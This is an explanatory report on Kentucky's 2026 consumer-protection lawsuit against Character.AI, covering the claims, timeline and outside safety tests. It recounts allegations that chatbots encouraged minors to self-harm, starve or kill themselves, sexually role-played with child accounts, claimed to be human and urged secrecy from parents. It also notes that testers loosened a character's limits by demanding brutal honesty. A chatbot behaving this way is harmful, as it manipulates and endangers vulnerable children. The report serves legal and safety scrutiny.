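# Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI over child safety

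## What is Character.AI, and what did Kentucky file?

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people talk with artificial characters, such as a cartoon dog or a long-dead emperor. Character Technologies, Inc., a Delaware corporation with its main office in Menlo Park, California, owns and runs it. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and both founders, alleging that the product harms children and that the company misled the public about its safety. Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), described the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a US state. The state's claims about the company's conduct are allegations until a court rules on them.

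### How the product works

Character.AI is a companion chatbot, which people use for conversation, role-play or a simulated relationship rather than to get tasks done. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes it as designed for interactive entertainment and not optimised for factual accuracy.

Character.AI runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model has no single personality of its own; it continues whatever text it receives. To give a character its personality, the company or a user writes a "definition" with a name, a description and some example dialogue. When somebody sends the character a message, the model uses the definition and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, to predict what the character would say next, and that prediction becomes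 the reply.

If a character is defined as a gruff lighthouse keeper who dislikes visitors, with a few lines of sample grumbling, the model can answer gruffly when asked what he ate for breakfast. Nobody has written that answer, but the preceding text makes a gruff one likely. The chat history shapes replies in the same way, so an hour spent on a romance, or on despair, becomes part of the text the model continues. The company also runs filters meant to catch harmful output, and Kentucky and the company disagree about how well they work.

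The authorship of these replies can be disputed, because one user may have written the character's definition, another may have typed half the conversation, and the company built the model that completes it. Kentucky argues that the replies are the company's own content because the company controls the model's architecture, training and safety filters.

Users can talk to their own characters or to ones made by other users, and the company adds new characters in response to demand and market trends. Character Technologies opened the website to the public around 16 September 2022 and released the Apple and Android apps around 23 May 2023. It added audio calls with characters in June 2024. The app is free, but a subscription called c.ai+ costs $9.99 a month and offers benefits including characters with a longer memory, control over the tone and length of replies, and the ability to skip the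 waiting room when the service is busy. Since November 2025, the company has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with characters.

The number of people who use Character.AI is less certain than the complaint suggests. Kentucky says the company has over 20 million monthly active users and that over 180 million people visit its website each month. For both numbers, the complaint cites a September 2025 page on DemandSage, a third-party statistics site, rather than company records. The larger number is nine times the smaller one, so it probably counts visits rather than people. Kentucky also cites an August 2025 press report that the platform has more than 100 million characters and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. With 20 million users, that would average roughly 100 minutes each, though many people may have tried the app only once while a smaller group spends hours on it.

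In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general gave a court a firmer number. Citing Kentucky's complaint, they said the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The number of users may be lower, since one person can open several accounts. Kentucky argues that the user databases necessarily include Kentuckians because they cover the whole US market with no geographic exclusion.

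### The parties, the court and the two versions of the complaint

The Commonwealth of Kentucky, acting through Coleman, is suing Character Technologies, Shazeer (its former chief executive) and De Freitas (its former president). The case is number 26-CI-00029 in Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court in Frankfort, before Judge Phillip J. Shepherd. Motley Rice, a private law firm, represents the state alongside Coleman's own lawyers. Kentucky has asked for a jury trial.

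The choice of court is open to some argument. *367.190 Injunction* (2025), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS), directs the attorney general to file in the county where the defendant lives or has its main place of business, or in a county where the unlawful practice took place. It names Franklin Circuit Court only for cases where the parties consent. Kentucky relies instead on KRS 452.460, a general statute that bases venue on where the injury occurred, and argues that an injury to the Commonwealth as a whole belongs in Franklin. It could presumably add that the app also reached people in Franklin County.

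Kentucky also wrote its complaint to keep the case in state court. A defendant can generally move a lawsuit to federal court if the claims arise under federal law, so the state brought claims only under Kentucky law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The complaint cites federal statutes only as a standard for judging whether the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive under Kentucky law.

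Kentucky first filed a 52-page redacted version of its complaint publicly. It asked the judge to keep the full text under seal for the time being, but took no position on whether it should stay sealed. The state redacted the complaint because Character Technologies had given Attorney General Coleman internal documents before the suit, under an agreement that he would redact anything the company marked confidential. Kentucky's consumer law also restricts what he may disclose from an investigation. Coleman filed the unredacted complaint on 7 October 2026, according to *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). Some of the most specific allegations, including quotations from chats that the state dates to 2025, therefore became public nine months after the case began.

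In Character.AI's first response, a spokesperson told a local news outlet that the company was reviewing the allegations. "Our highest priority is the safety and well-being of our ..." said the statement, which LegalReader reproduced. The company also said it had gone much further than the law requires by withdrawing open-ended chat from minors.

### What kind of lawsuit this is

Kentucky's case is a civil enforcement action, in which a government asks a court to find that someone broke a law, order them to stop, and usually make them pay a penalty. It is not a criminal prosecution, so nobody can go to prison as a result.

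Kentucky's lawsuit also differs from those families have brought against the company. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him. A parent suing over a child's death has to connect the product to that death, and any damages compensate the family. The parent can also settle, as Garcia did with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, and a settlement ordinarily ends the dispute without a verdict.

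Kentucky's complaint describes Sewell's death at length, but no child or parent is a plaintiff. The state wants a judgment on how the company treated the public. Its closing list of requests consists mainly of permanent injunctions (court orders to stop the unlawful practices), civil penalties, and disgorgement (handing over money gained through wrongful conduct), and includes no damages for an injured child. Two of the state's counts mention restitution, so some repayment to consumers is possible. But Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS) 15.020 puts any money the state recovers in such an action under KRS 48.005, a separate statute on public funds. A Kentucky family would be unwise to wait for this case to compensate it for its own loss.

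To get an injunction, a private plaintiff normally has to show that irreparable harm will follow without one and that money would not be an adequate remedy. KRS 367.190 excuses the attorney general from proving either, but the state still has to prove that the company's practices were unlawful.

### Where the attorney general gets the power to sue

Most of Coleman's authority comes from the Consumer Protection Act, Kentucky's general law against unfair, false, misleading or deceptive business practices (KRS 367.110 and following). Under KRS 367.190, he may sue in the Commonwealth's name when he has "reason to believe" that someone is using such a practice and a case would be in the public interest. That standard is easy to meet. Coleman states in the complaint that he has determined that the suit is in the public interest.

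Kentucky also brings a claim that the Act does not cover, unjust enrichment, which comes from the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. For that claim the state relies on KRS 15.020, which defines the attorney general's office. The statute gives the attorney general "all common law duties and authority" belonging to the post, as quoted on the office's page *Kentucky's Attorney General*. It also assigns the attorney general litigation "in which the Commonwealth has an interest", according to the 2022 text on Justia.

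Kentucky also relies on an older doctrine, *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), which lets a state sue on behalf of its residents to protect their general well-being without any of them having to join the case. The state invokes it for the whole lawsuit and again specifically for unjust enrichment.

### The five counts

A count is a separate legal claim, and a court can accept one and reject another even when both rest on the same facts. Kentucky brings all five counts against all three defendants.

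| Count | Legal basis | What the state alleges |
|---|---|---|
| I | Consumer Protection Act | The defendants misrepresented the product's safety and concealed its risks. |
| II | Consumer Protection Act | They unfairly collected children's data and made money from it. |
| III | Consumer Data Protection Act, Kentucky's new privacy law | Continuing to process young children's data without parental consent breaches the Act. |
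| IV | KRS 365.732 and 365.734; Kentucky Constitution, sections 1 and 10 | They handled children's sensitive data without parental consent or sufficient security. |
| V | Unjust enrichment (common law) | They should give up what they gained from the conduct above. |

Kentucky repeatedly calls Character.AI "defective" and "unreasonably dangerous", terms from product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from faulty goods. But none of the five counts is for product liability or negligence. The state uses its allegations about dangerous design mainly to argue that the company's practices were unfair and that its assurances of safety were false. Three of the five counts concern data and privacy, although the chats with children have drawn most of the attention.

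### Timeline

Most of the dates up to the day of filing come from the complaint. Dates for later events come from Horwitz, Bot Mutiny, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public on the web. |
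| 23 May 2023 | The mobile apps come out; the paid subscription starts the same month. |
| August 2024 | Character Technologies announces a licensing agreement with Google, which rehires both founders that year. |
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues in Florida; the company announces safety changes the same day. |
| 9 December 2024 | Two families sue in federal court in Texas. |
| 12 December 2024 | The company announces further restrictions for users under 18. |
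| 25 March 2025 | The company introduces Parental Insights, a report for parents on time spent in the app. |
| 15–16 September 2025 | Three more families sue, two in Colorado and one in New York. |
| 29 October 2025 | The company announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s in late November. |
| December 2025 | Forty-two attorneys general write to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbot safeguards. |
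| 1 January 2026 | Kentucky's Consumer Data Protection Act takes effect. |
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle Garcia's lawsuit. |
| 7 October 2026 | Kentucky files the unredacted complaint. |
| 12 October 2026 | Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. |
| 14 October 2026 | Forty attorneys general file a notice in the bankruptcy case, asking for protections in any sale. |
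| November 2026 | Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data. |

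## What does the state say the chatbots did to children?

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI let children use its chatbots with almost no age check, gave them characters that acted like devoted friends or lovers, and did too little when conversations turned to sex, self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. The state's evidence comes partly from press reports and other people's lawsuits, which were public in January 2026, and partly from the findings of its own investigation, which were redacted until October.

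### The alleged design faults

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that until late 2025, Character.AI asked new users for a birth date and accepted whatever they typed, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 25 escaped any limits on minors' accounts. In October 2025, the company announced that it had begun using age assurance, which means estimating or checking users' ages by methods beyond asking for a birth date. Kentucky alleges that children still reach open-ended chat by using false birth dates and well-known workarounds. It makes that allegation partly "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove first-hand.

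Kentucky alleges that children on the platform could meet characters that insisted they were human, despite a notice in each chat that the character is not a real person. A model can make this claim without being programmed to, because it generates likely replies. If a character's definition describes a 19-year-old who works in a coffee shop, "of course I'm real" is a likely answer to "are you real?" The company could train the model or filter its replies to prevent this, but the state accuses it of deliberately building characters that pass for people so that users grow attached to them.

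As evidence, the state reproduces August 2024 App Store reviews taken from Megan Garcia's lawsuit and quotes a company statement that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". Coleman's lawyers call the statement marketing, but their footnote cites a help page for users who suspected that a real person had started typing. In that context, the statement reads more like an explanation than a sales pitch. The page still supports the state's case a little, since the company presumably wrote it because users were confused.

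Kentucky argues that children are easier to confuse than adults. It cites a June 2025 health advisory in which the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents question a chatbot's accuracy and intentions less than adults do, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. The state also points to characters based on Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street as a sign that Character.AI wanted to attract children. Users can create characters too, so the presence of these characters does not show that the company created them. In 2025 Disney demanded that the company remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative, and the company said it had removed them.

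Character.AI says it filters harmful content, but Kentucky calls the filters "reactive rather than preventive". The state's main public example is from November 2024, when a reporter for the technology site Futurism opened an account with a stated age of 16 and talked to a character that promoted anorexia. The character gave extreme advice on diet and exercise. A warning appeared only afterwards, and the reporter could continue the conversation. Kentucky also cites a finding by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, that teenagers could easily reach sexual role-play in voice mode.

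Some characters have titles such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor", and Kentucky alleges that they give minors mental health advice without any qualifications. In December 2024 the company strengthened the disclaimer on these characters but kept them available. The states that filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case describe the same kind of character, according to the Illinois Attorney General. A disclaimer may be enough for an adult who is role-playing therapy, but Kentucky is concerned about a distressed 13-year-old who turns to a "therapist" character in the middle of the night.

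The state is slightly inconsistent about parental controls. Early in the complaint it says Character.AI "lacks parental controls", but later it says the existing ones were "largely ineffective". The second claim fits the facts the state sets out. From March 2025, parents could receive a weekly report on how long their child spent in the app and which characters the child talked to most, but not on the content of the chats. According to press coverage that the state cites, a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. The company described the tool as a "first step".

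Kentucky also says the company gave families no clear warning about any of this. The notice in each chat says that the character is not real, but does not warn parents that the character might engage a child in sexual role-play or talk approvingly about suicide. The state considers that omission deceptive in itself.

### Why the state blacked out parts of its own complaint

The redactions in the January version covered user numbers, a passage on the company's position as of March 2025, most of the quoted chats, and the substance of three messages people had sent the company that year. Kentucky's consumer law alone might not have required these redactions. KRS 367.250 lets the attorney general disclose what an investigation finds to the extent "necessary for law enforcement purposes in the public interest", which could well cover quoting it in a lawsuit. His agreement with Character Technologies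 was stricter because it let the company, rather than a judge, decide what was confidential.

Kentucky courts presume that the public may read court records. A judge can seal a document if the reasons for secrecy outweigh that right, which carries more weight the more the document matters to the court's decision. A complaint matters a great deal, so permanent secrecy was hard to justify.

In its motion, Kentucky asked for a seal only until the court decided whether the company's markings were proper. The state argued that witnesses and targets of future investigations might refuse to hand over documents if they could not trust a promise of confidentiality. It also reserved the right to challenge the redactions and said it would ask the defendants to agree to a less redacted version.

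Coleman's lawyers told the court that the public version contained everything that had already come out elsewhere, so the redacted passages were new. Many of them probably came from the company's own files, and the company would find it harder to dismiss its own records as contrived than a newspaper's experiment.

### What the unredacted complaint added

Coleman's office shared the full text with Reuters, where Horwitz described several of the restored examples from 2025.

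The state describes a chat in which a user felt bad about how they looked, and the chatbot insulted their weight and recommended going without food. In another chat, a user was considering self-injury. The chatbot encouraged it, suggested a way to go further, and presented the result as a way to feel better.

In a third example, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as "just a kid" with a mental illness, and told them to kill themselves. This appears to be the exchange that the January version dates to 14 March, in which the help centre replied with an automated message promising to look further into the report. The state also cites a complaint that "another minor" submitted on 8 June 2025, which implies that it regards the March user as a minor too. The state's only other item from 2025 is a 20 January message from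 a reporter about a marketing email the company had sent her.

These emails contain a user's report of what a chatbot wrote, so they are weaker evidence of its words than a transcript would be, though they may be better evidence of what the company knew. If Character Technologies received such reports in March and June, it can hardly say that nobody had told it about the problem, and its knowledge bears on whether any violation was willful.

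Character Technologies announced new safety measures in October and December 2024, and Kentucky argues that the chats and complaints of 2025 could not have happened if those measures worked. That argument is strong for self-harm, because the October changes included a pop-up that directed anyone who typed certain phrases to a suicide prevention line. It is weaker for some other content, because several of the restrictions applied only to accounts registered to minors. A harmful chat on an adult's account would not show that the filters for teenagers had failed.

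It is still hard to say how many children were exposed. Kentucky alleges that the company tracks its US users by age group, including declared minors and children under 13. The most useful public figure comes from the bankruptcy case. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), more than 2.1 million of the company's US accounts, about one in ten, belong to people registered as minors. The true share is probably higher, because the figure counts only children who gave an age under 18 at a time when nobody checked ages.

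Kentucky has a little over one percent of the US population. If its teenagers use the app as much as others do, they would have about 28,000 of those accounts, though some will be duplicates or long abandoned. Coleman's estimate is lower and vaguer. Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes him as saying that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians actively use Character.AI, "including thousands under the age of 18". The two figures are compatible, since he was counting active users.

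### Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta

The longest accounts in Kentucky's complaint are of two children who died by suicide. The state retells what their families alleged in their own lawsuits and does not claim to have investigated either death independently.

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI at 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, his parents had limited his internet use and warned him about predatory strangers and bullying, but had never heard of large language models. Within about two months, they saw him withdraw and spend more time alone in his bedroom. He had trouble at school, and doctors diagnosed him with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. He was also paying for a Character.AI subscription.

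Garcia alleges that Sewell had highly sexual conversations with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and that one of them urged him to be with it alone. When he began to express suicidal thoughts, the chatbot echoed them. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany", one of the characters, that he felt he had fallen in love with her, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. According to the police report that Garcia cites, his last act was to tell Dany that he was coming home, and he died seconds after the reply.

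Juliana Peralta was 13 and lived in Colorado. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued in September 2025. They allege that she grew closest to "Hero", a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*, which told her how much it loved her. Other chatbots drew her into sexual conversations, and one described violent and abusive sexual acts. She pulled away from her friends and family. In October 2023 she told Hero that she was planning to write a suicide letter, and she died on 8 November. The police found the app open on her phone, showing a romantic conversation.

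Kentucky also cites a December 2025 report by the CBS News programme *60 Minutes* that Juliana had mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself. The app never alerted her parents or sought other help for her. The company declined an interview for the programme and said in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

The state mentions other families more briefly. In a Texas suit, the family of an autistic 17-year-old alleges that chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and suggested he could kill his parents for limiting his screen time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). Other cases from Colorado and New York involve sexualised conversations with children who survived.

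### How good is this evidence?

The restored chats are the most valuable part of the state's case, but Kentucky has yet to explain where they came from. Horwitz noted that it is unclear how they were produced. This matters because the model builds its replies on the text it receives. A user might have defined the character as a bully, or spent an hour steering it towards cruelty. A transcript from an employee testing the filters would also look much the same as one from a lonely teenager. To tell them apart, a court would need the whole conversation, the character's definition and the account details, all of which the company should have.

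Kentucky can fairly answer that a filter against encouraging self-harm should work no matter who began the role-play, especially on a service that could not tell which users were children. But the users' ages still matter to the allegation that the chatbots harmed children. Horwitz found that the filing did not give the ages of everyone involved, though the state alleges that at least some were minors.

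A few terrible chats also show little about how often such chats occur. A platform as busy as Character.AI will produce some awful replies even with good filters. One sentence in the January version seems to have given a count of a certain kind of chat thread, but both the number and the kind are blacked out. Such a count could be more useful than any single quotation if the state also showed how many threads were searched and how they were chosen.

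After the full complaint came out, the journalist Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tested the platform for the technology site Android Authority and could not get similar replies. We can infer very little from this about the chatbots' behaviour in 2025, because the company had since changed its product, the model's replies vary between attempts, and a reporter's short trial differs from months of intimate conversation. The test is weak evidence that harmful replies are now harder to obtain.

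The messages, if authentic, show what the chatbots wrote to Sewell and Juliana, and a reader does not need an expert to find them alarming. But they do not settle whether the chatbots caused the two deaths. Teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy, and a decline that begins a month or two after sign-up fits that explanation as well as it fits the families'. A chatbot could also have made an already unhappy child worse. In Sewell's case, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward in 2025, but the parties settled before a jury could consider the question.

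Both children also died before the company's safety changes of late 2024. When Coleman announced the suit, he referred to "the 2025 suicide of a 13-year-old Colorado girl", according to LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026), but his own complaint gives the date as November 2023. The mistake matters because a death in 2025 would suggest that the new protections had failed to save a child. Juliana's death can show how the product treated a 13-year-old in 2023, but Kentucky has to rely on the 2025 chats and complaints and on outside tests to show what the product was like after the changes.

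Character Technologies has disputed the suit in general terms. "We will continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety," it said in a January statement carried by the public radio station WKMS (2026). It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the restored passages.

### Does Kentucky need to find a Kentucky child?

Coleman said in January that "too many children – including in Kentucky" had fallen prey to the technology. The complaint he filed that day does not name or describe a child in Kentucky. Sewell lived in Florida and Juliana in Colorado. The other families sued in Texas, Colorado and New York, and Horwitz's account of the restored chats does not place any of the users in Kentucky.

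That gap would defeat a wrongful death suit. It matters less under the Consumer Protection Act, which does not require the state to identify a particular victim. The attorney general may act against a person who "is using, has used, or is about to use" an unlawful practice, so he can sue before anyone is harmed. If the company told Kentucky parents that its app was safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, that assurance could be unlawful even if their own children were not harmed.

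The state still has to tie the conduct to Kentucky. It points to paid subscriptions, the collection of Kentuckians' data, and the sale of the app throughout the state. Character Technologies also registered to do business there in August 2023 and lost that status in October 2024 because it had not filed an annual report.

Evidence from Kentucky would help most with the allegation that the company's practices were unfair, where the state itself pleads that they caused Kentucky consumers harm they could not reasonably avoid. A jury could infer such harm from the number of users in Kentucky and the way the product behaved elsewhere. The inference would be much easier with a Kentucky teenager's chat history, which the company's databases may well contain.

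## What do tests and studies outside the case show?

Advocacy groups have tested Character.AI with accounts that posed as children, and pollsters have asked thousands of teenagers how they use chatbots. The tests clearly show that Character.AI could send minors harmful replies, at least until the company withdrew open-ended chat from them in November 2025. The evidence is much weaker on how often it did so and on whether using it worsens children's mental health or leads them to hurt themselves. Kentucky sometimes claims more than this evidence supports.

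### Can Character.AI send a minor harmful replies?

Kentucky relies heavily on Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which the nonprofit prepared with advice from two mental health specialists at Stanford. Testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and on adults, and tried to draw out sexual content, violence, manipulation, verbal abuse, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm. On the teenage accounts, the chatbots refused many of the sexual prompts, but some testers met no apparent limits when they spoke instead of typing. One character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had explicitly said they were 14.

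The results on self-harm were better than Kentucky's summary suggests. When a tester gave an obvious sign of danger, the chatbot generally replied with a suicide hotline or another suitable response. It did worse with subtler signs. One tester talked about hearing voices and not eating, and showed other symptoms of mania. A character that had earlier expressed concern became enthusiastic about the tester going camping away from other people. A filter that looks for particular phrases could easily miss a conversation like that, because no message in it has to mention suicide.

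Some of the examples are weaker evidence about children. The conversation about mixing illegal drugs came from an account modelled on a 21-year-old. Testers also pressed the characters hard at times. For instance, they ordered one to be brutally honest and not hold back, which seemed to loosen its other limits for a while, though a teenager could type the same thing. Even though the testers were looking for problems, they stopped noticing the disclaimer in each chat that the character is not a real person.

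A Character.AI spokesperson said the company had declined to fill out a "disclosure form asking for a large amount of proprietary information" before the assessment came out, according to Egypt Independent.

The best test of children's accounts is ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers from this family advocacy group, working with the campaign group Heat Initiative, invented five children aged 12 to 15. They registered an account for each child as a minor and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. Characters with adult personas flirted with the supposed children and simulated sexual acts with them, and several told them to hide the relationship from their parents. Another character told one of them to stop taking prescribed mental health medication.

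These results supplement the state's evidence, because the chats in the unredacted complaint may have come from adults' accounts. ParentsTogether Action used minors' accounts months after the company's December 2024 restrictions and still got sexual role-play. It published the full transcripts, so the company can check whether the researchers provoked the replies.

Kentucky cites ParentsTogether Action's study through *60 Minutes*, which featured it on 7 December 2025, but does not clearly separate it from the programme's own later test. The state says the programme's investigation took place after the company had announced its changes, and that "researchers" could still log in with a fake age and click past a suicide-help message. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) shows that ParentsTogether Action released its study in September, before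 the under-18 restrictions. In the later test, the programme's staff lied about their age to reach the adult version, told a character that they wanted to die, closed the link to mental health resources that appeared, and kept chatting.

That second test shows that a user could get past the age check and dismiss the warning. It doesn't show that the character encouraged suicide, and CBS News did not report that it had. Kentucky also describes a conversation about cocaine between a "teen participant" and a character imitating the football player Travis Kelce. The participant was an adult researcher posing as a teenage girl.

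Other chatbots have failed similar tests. Common Sense Media (2025) advised in August that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI, and in October Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk", which is milder than the "Unacceptable" rating it had given Character.AI. Researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically warned them about dangerous behaviour and then helped them plan it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). Character Technologies could argue that nobody in the industry had solved the problem. That argument would help it against a claim that it was unusually careless, but much less against a claim that it told parents the product was safe.

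### How often does it happen?

ParentsTogether Action logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of conversation, or roughly one every four and a half minutes.

| Type of harm | Replies logged |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

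This is the closest available figure to a public failure rate for Character.AI, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would encounter harmful replies. The researchers counted every harmful reply separately, so one role-play that had turned sexual could add dozens to the total. They also talked to 50 popular characters for 15 minutes each, then kept only the 26 that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user. The first round took 12.5 hours, about a quarter of the testing time, and the rest went to those 26 characters. In some conversations, the researchers brought up the sensitive topic themselves.

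The definition of harm was broad too. Emotional manipulation included characters that claimed to be human or said they felt abandoned when the child was away. Some judges might find that creepy rather than harmful. Still, the researchers got a reply in the sexual category about every ten minutes on accounts identified as children's. I'd guess that rate is about right for a curious 13-year-old who goes looking for romance, and far too high for one who wants help with a story about dragons.

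Common Sense Media's assessment is less useful here because it mostly describes its results with words like "many" and "some". Its overall rating doesn't show how often harm occurs either, because it combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A rare but severe failure could therefore earn the same rating as a common, milder one.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey on which Kentucky also relies, found that 34% of teenagers who had used AI companions said one had made them uncomfortable. Most of them said this had happened only once or twice, or occasionally, while 6% of all users said it happened frequently. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a broader survey of children aged 9 to 17, found that 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for someone their age, including 8% who had seen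 such content more than once. Only a third of the affected children had told a trusted adult, so parents' complaints probably reflect a small part of the problem.

Neither figure is specific to Character.AI. As Robb and Mann point out, children may also fail to recognise a manipulative conversation as bad. Others may feel uncomfortable about something trivial. The 2026 survey took place in March, four months after the company withdrew open-ended chat from minors.

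The company could settle much of this by having independent reviewers count the harmful replies in a random sample of old chats from minors' accounts. Outsiders can't do that, and even their small tests carry some legal risk. Common Sense Media (2025) told US senators that its assessments technically breach the terms of service of nearly every major platform it evaluates, and that this legal uncertainty could discourage research.

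### How many teenagers use it?

Kentucky says that 72% of teenagers reported using "AI companions like Character.AI". That number comes from a survey by Robb and Mann, but they counted anybody who had tried a companion even once. They also told respondents that companions could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude if people used them as companions, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted.

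*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 1,458 teenagers about named products in autumn 2025. Only 9% said they used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so 9% would be about 1.9 million people. That is close to the 2.1 million US accounts that the company's records list as belonging to minors, which makes both numbers more believable.

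Teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 a year were twice as likely to use Character.AI as those in richer households (14% vs. 7%). Kentucky's incomes are below the national average, so the share of its teenagers who use Character.AI may be somewhat higher than the national 9%.

The state makes several mistakes with the Robb and Mann survey:

- It says that 52% of the teenagers who had used companions were regular users. The 52% is a share of all teenagers, so Kentucky has accidentally understated its own point. Axios made the same mistake.
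- It says that more than a third of teenagers choose companions over humans for serious conversations. The real figure is 33% of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers, and about half of those had done it only once or twice.
- Its footnotes name two of the survey's donors as the authors.

None of this would sink the case, but a defence lawyer could use it to ask what else the state had misread.

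The survey also has a sampling weakness. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 teenagers, of whom 719 came from a panel recruited randomly to represent the population. The other 341 came from a panel that was not recruited this way, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Weighting can correct for some of the differences between the two groups, but not for everything that leads people to join the second kind of panel.

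Outside research supports one of the state's figures. Kentucky says that 12% of teenagers use companions for emotional or mental health support. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew report by McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The two surveys asked different questions, but they suggest that about one teenager in eight has confided in a chatbot. Far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI, so presumably many of those conversations did not take place on Character.AI.

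Kentucky also cites an October 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. The state adds that most students said "they or a friend" had held a back-and-forth conversation with AI. That wording includes students who have never used a chatbot but have a friend who has. Both findings concern AI in general, so they help explain why the state is worried but show little about Character.AI.

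### Does using it harm children's mental health?

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users were also slightly less happy, averaging 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for children who never used AI.

But loneliness may lead children to use AI, or something else, such as trouble at school, may cause both. Common Sense Media says that a single survey cannot show which explanation is right. The survey also covered every kind of AI, including the summaries at the top of Google's search results, and Character.AI is not on its list of the tools children use most.

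Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers can compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who do not. In its assessment of Character.AI, Common Sense Media discusses *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a week-long study in which loneliness fell most on the first day. The organization objects that a week is too short, and that loneliness followed a similar pattern in the control group, who did not use a companion. If that is right, some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study.

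It also discusses a more favourable survey of students who used Replika, another companion chatbot. Only students who had used it for more than a month could take part. This seriously weakens any claim of benefit, because anyone who felt worse and quit in the first two weeks would have been left out. Replika was also not programmed to start intimate relationships when the researchers collected their data in late 2021, so the results may not apply to chatbots that do.

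As evidence of harm, Common Sense Media cites a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The finding has the same weakness as the survey of children, because lonelier people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more. Common Sense Media concedes that four weeks is too short to settle whether companions relieve loneliness, so it should be equally cautious about inferring harm from the study.

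None of these studies followed minors on Character.AI, and loneliness is a very different outcome from self-harm. Suicide is also too rare for surveys of 1,000 to 1,500 young people to detect an effect on it.

Some of the evidence favours the company. Robb and Mann found that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with the companions, and that 39% had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life. These figures are self-reported, so they don't prove a benefit, but they suggest that most users are not withdrawing from other people.

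However, average results can obscure a small group who are doing badly. In the 2026 survey, 5% of children said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 14% of those who were often lonely. If Character.AI does serious harm, it may mainly affect children like these.

The complaint cites two expert documents on how that could happen. The American Psychological Association's June 2025 advisory warns that adolescents may trust characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. Common Sense Media's November 2025 review of chatbots for mental health support, as Kentucky quotes it, says the chatbots miss warning signs and that an empathetic tone can delay real help. If so, a chatbot could harm a child without encouraging self-harm, by replacing a conversation with an adult who would have noticed the warning signs.

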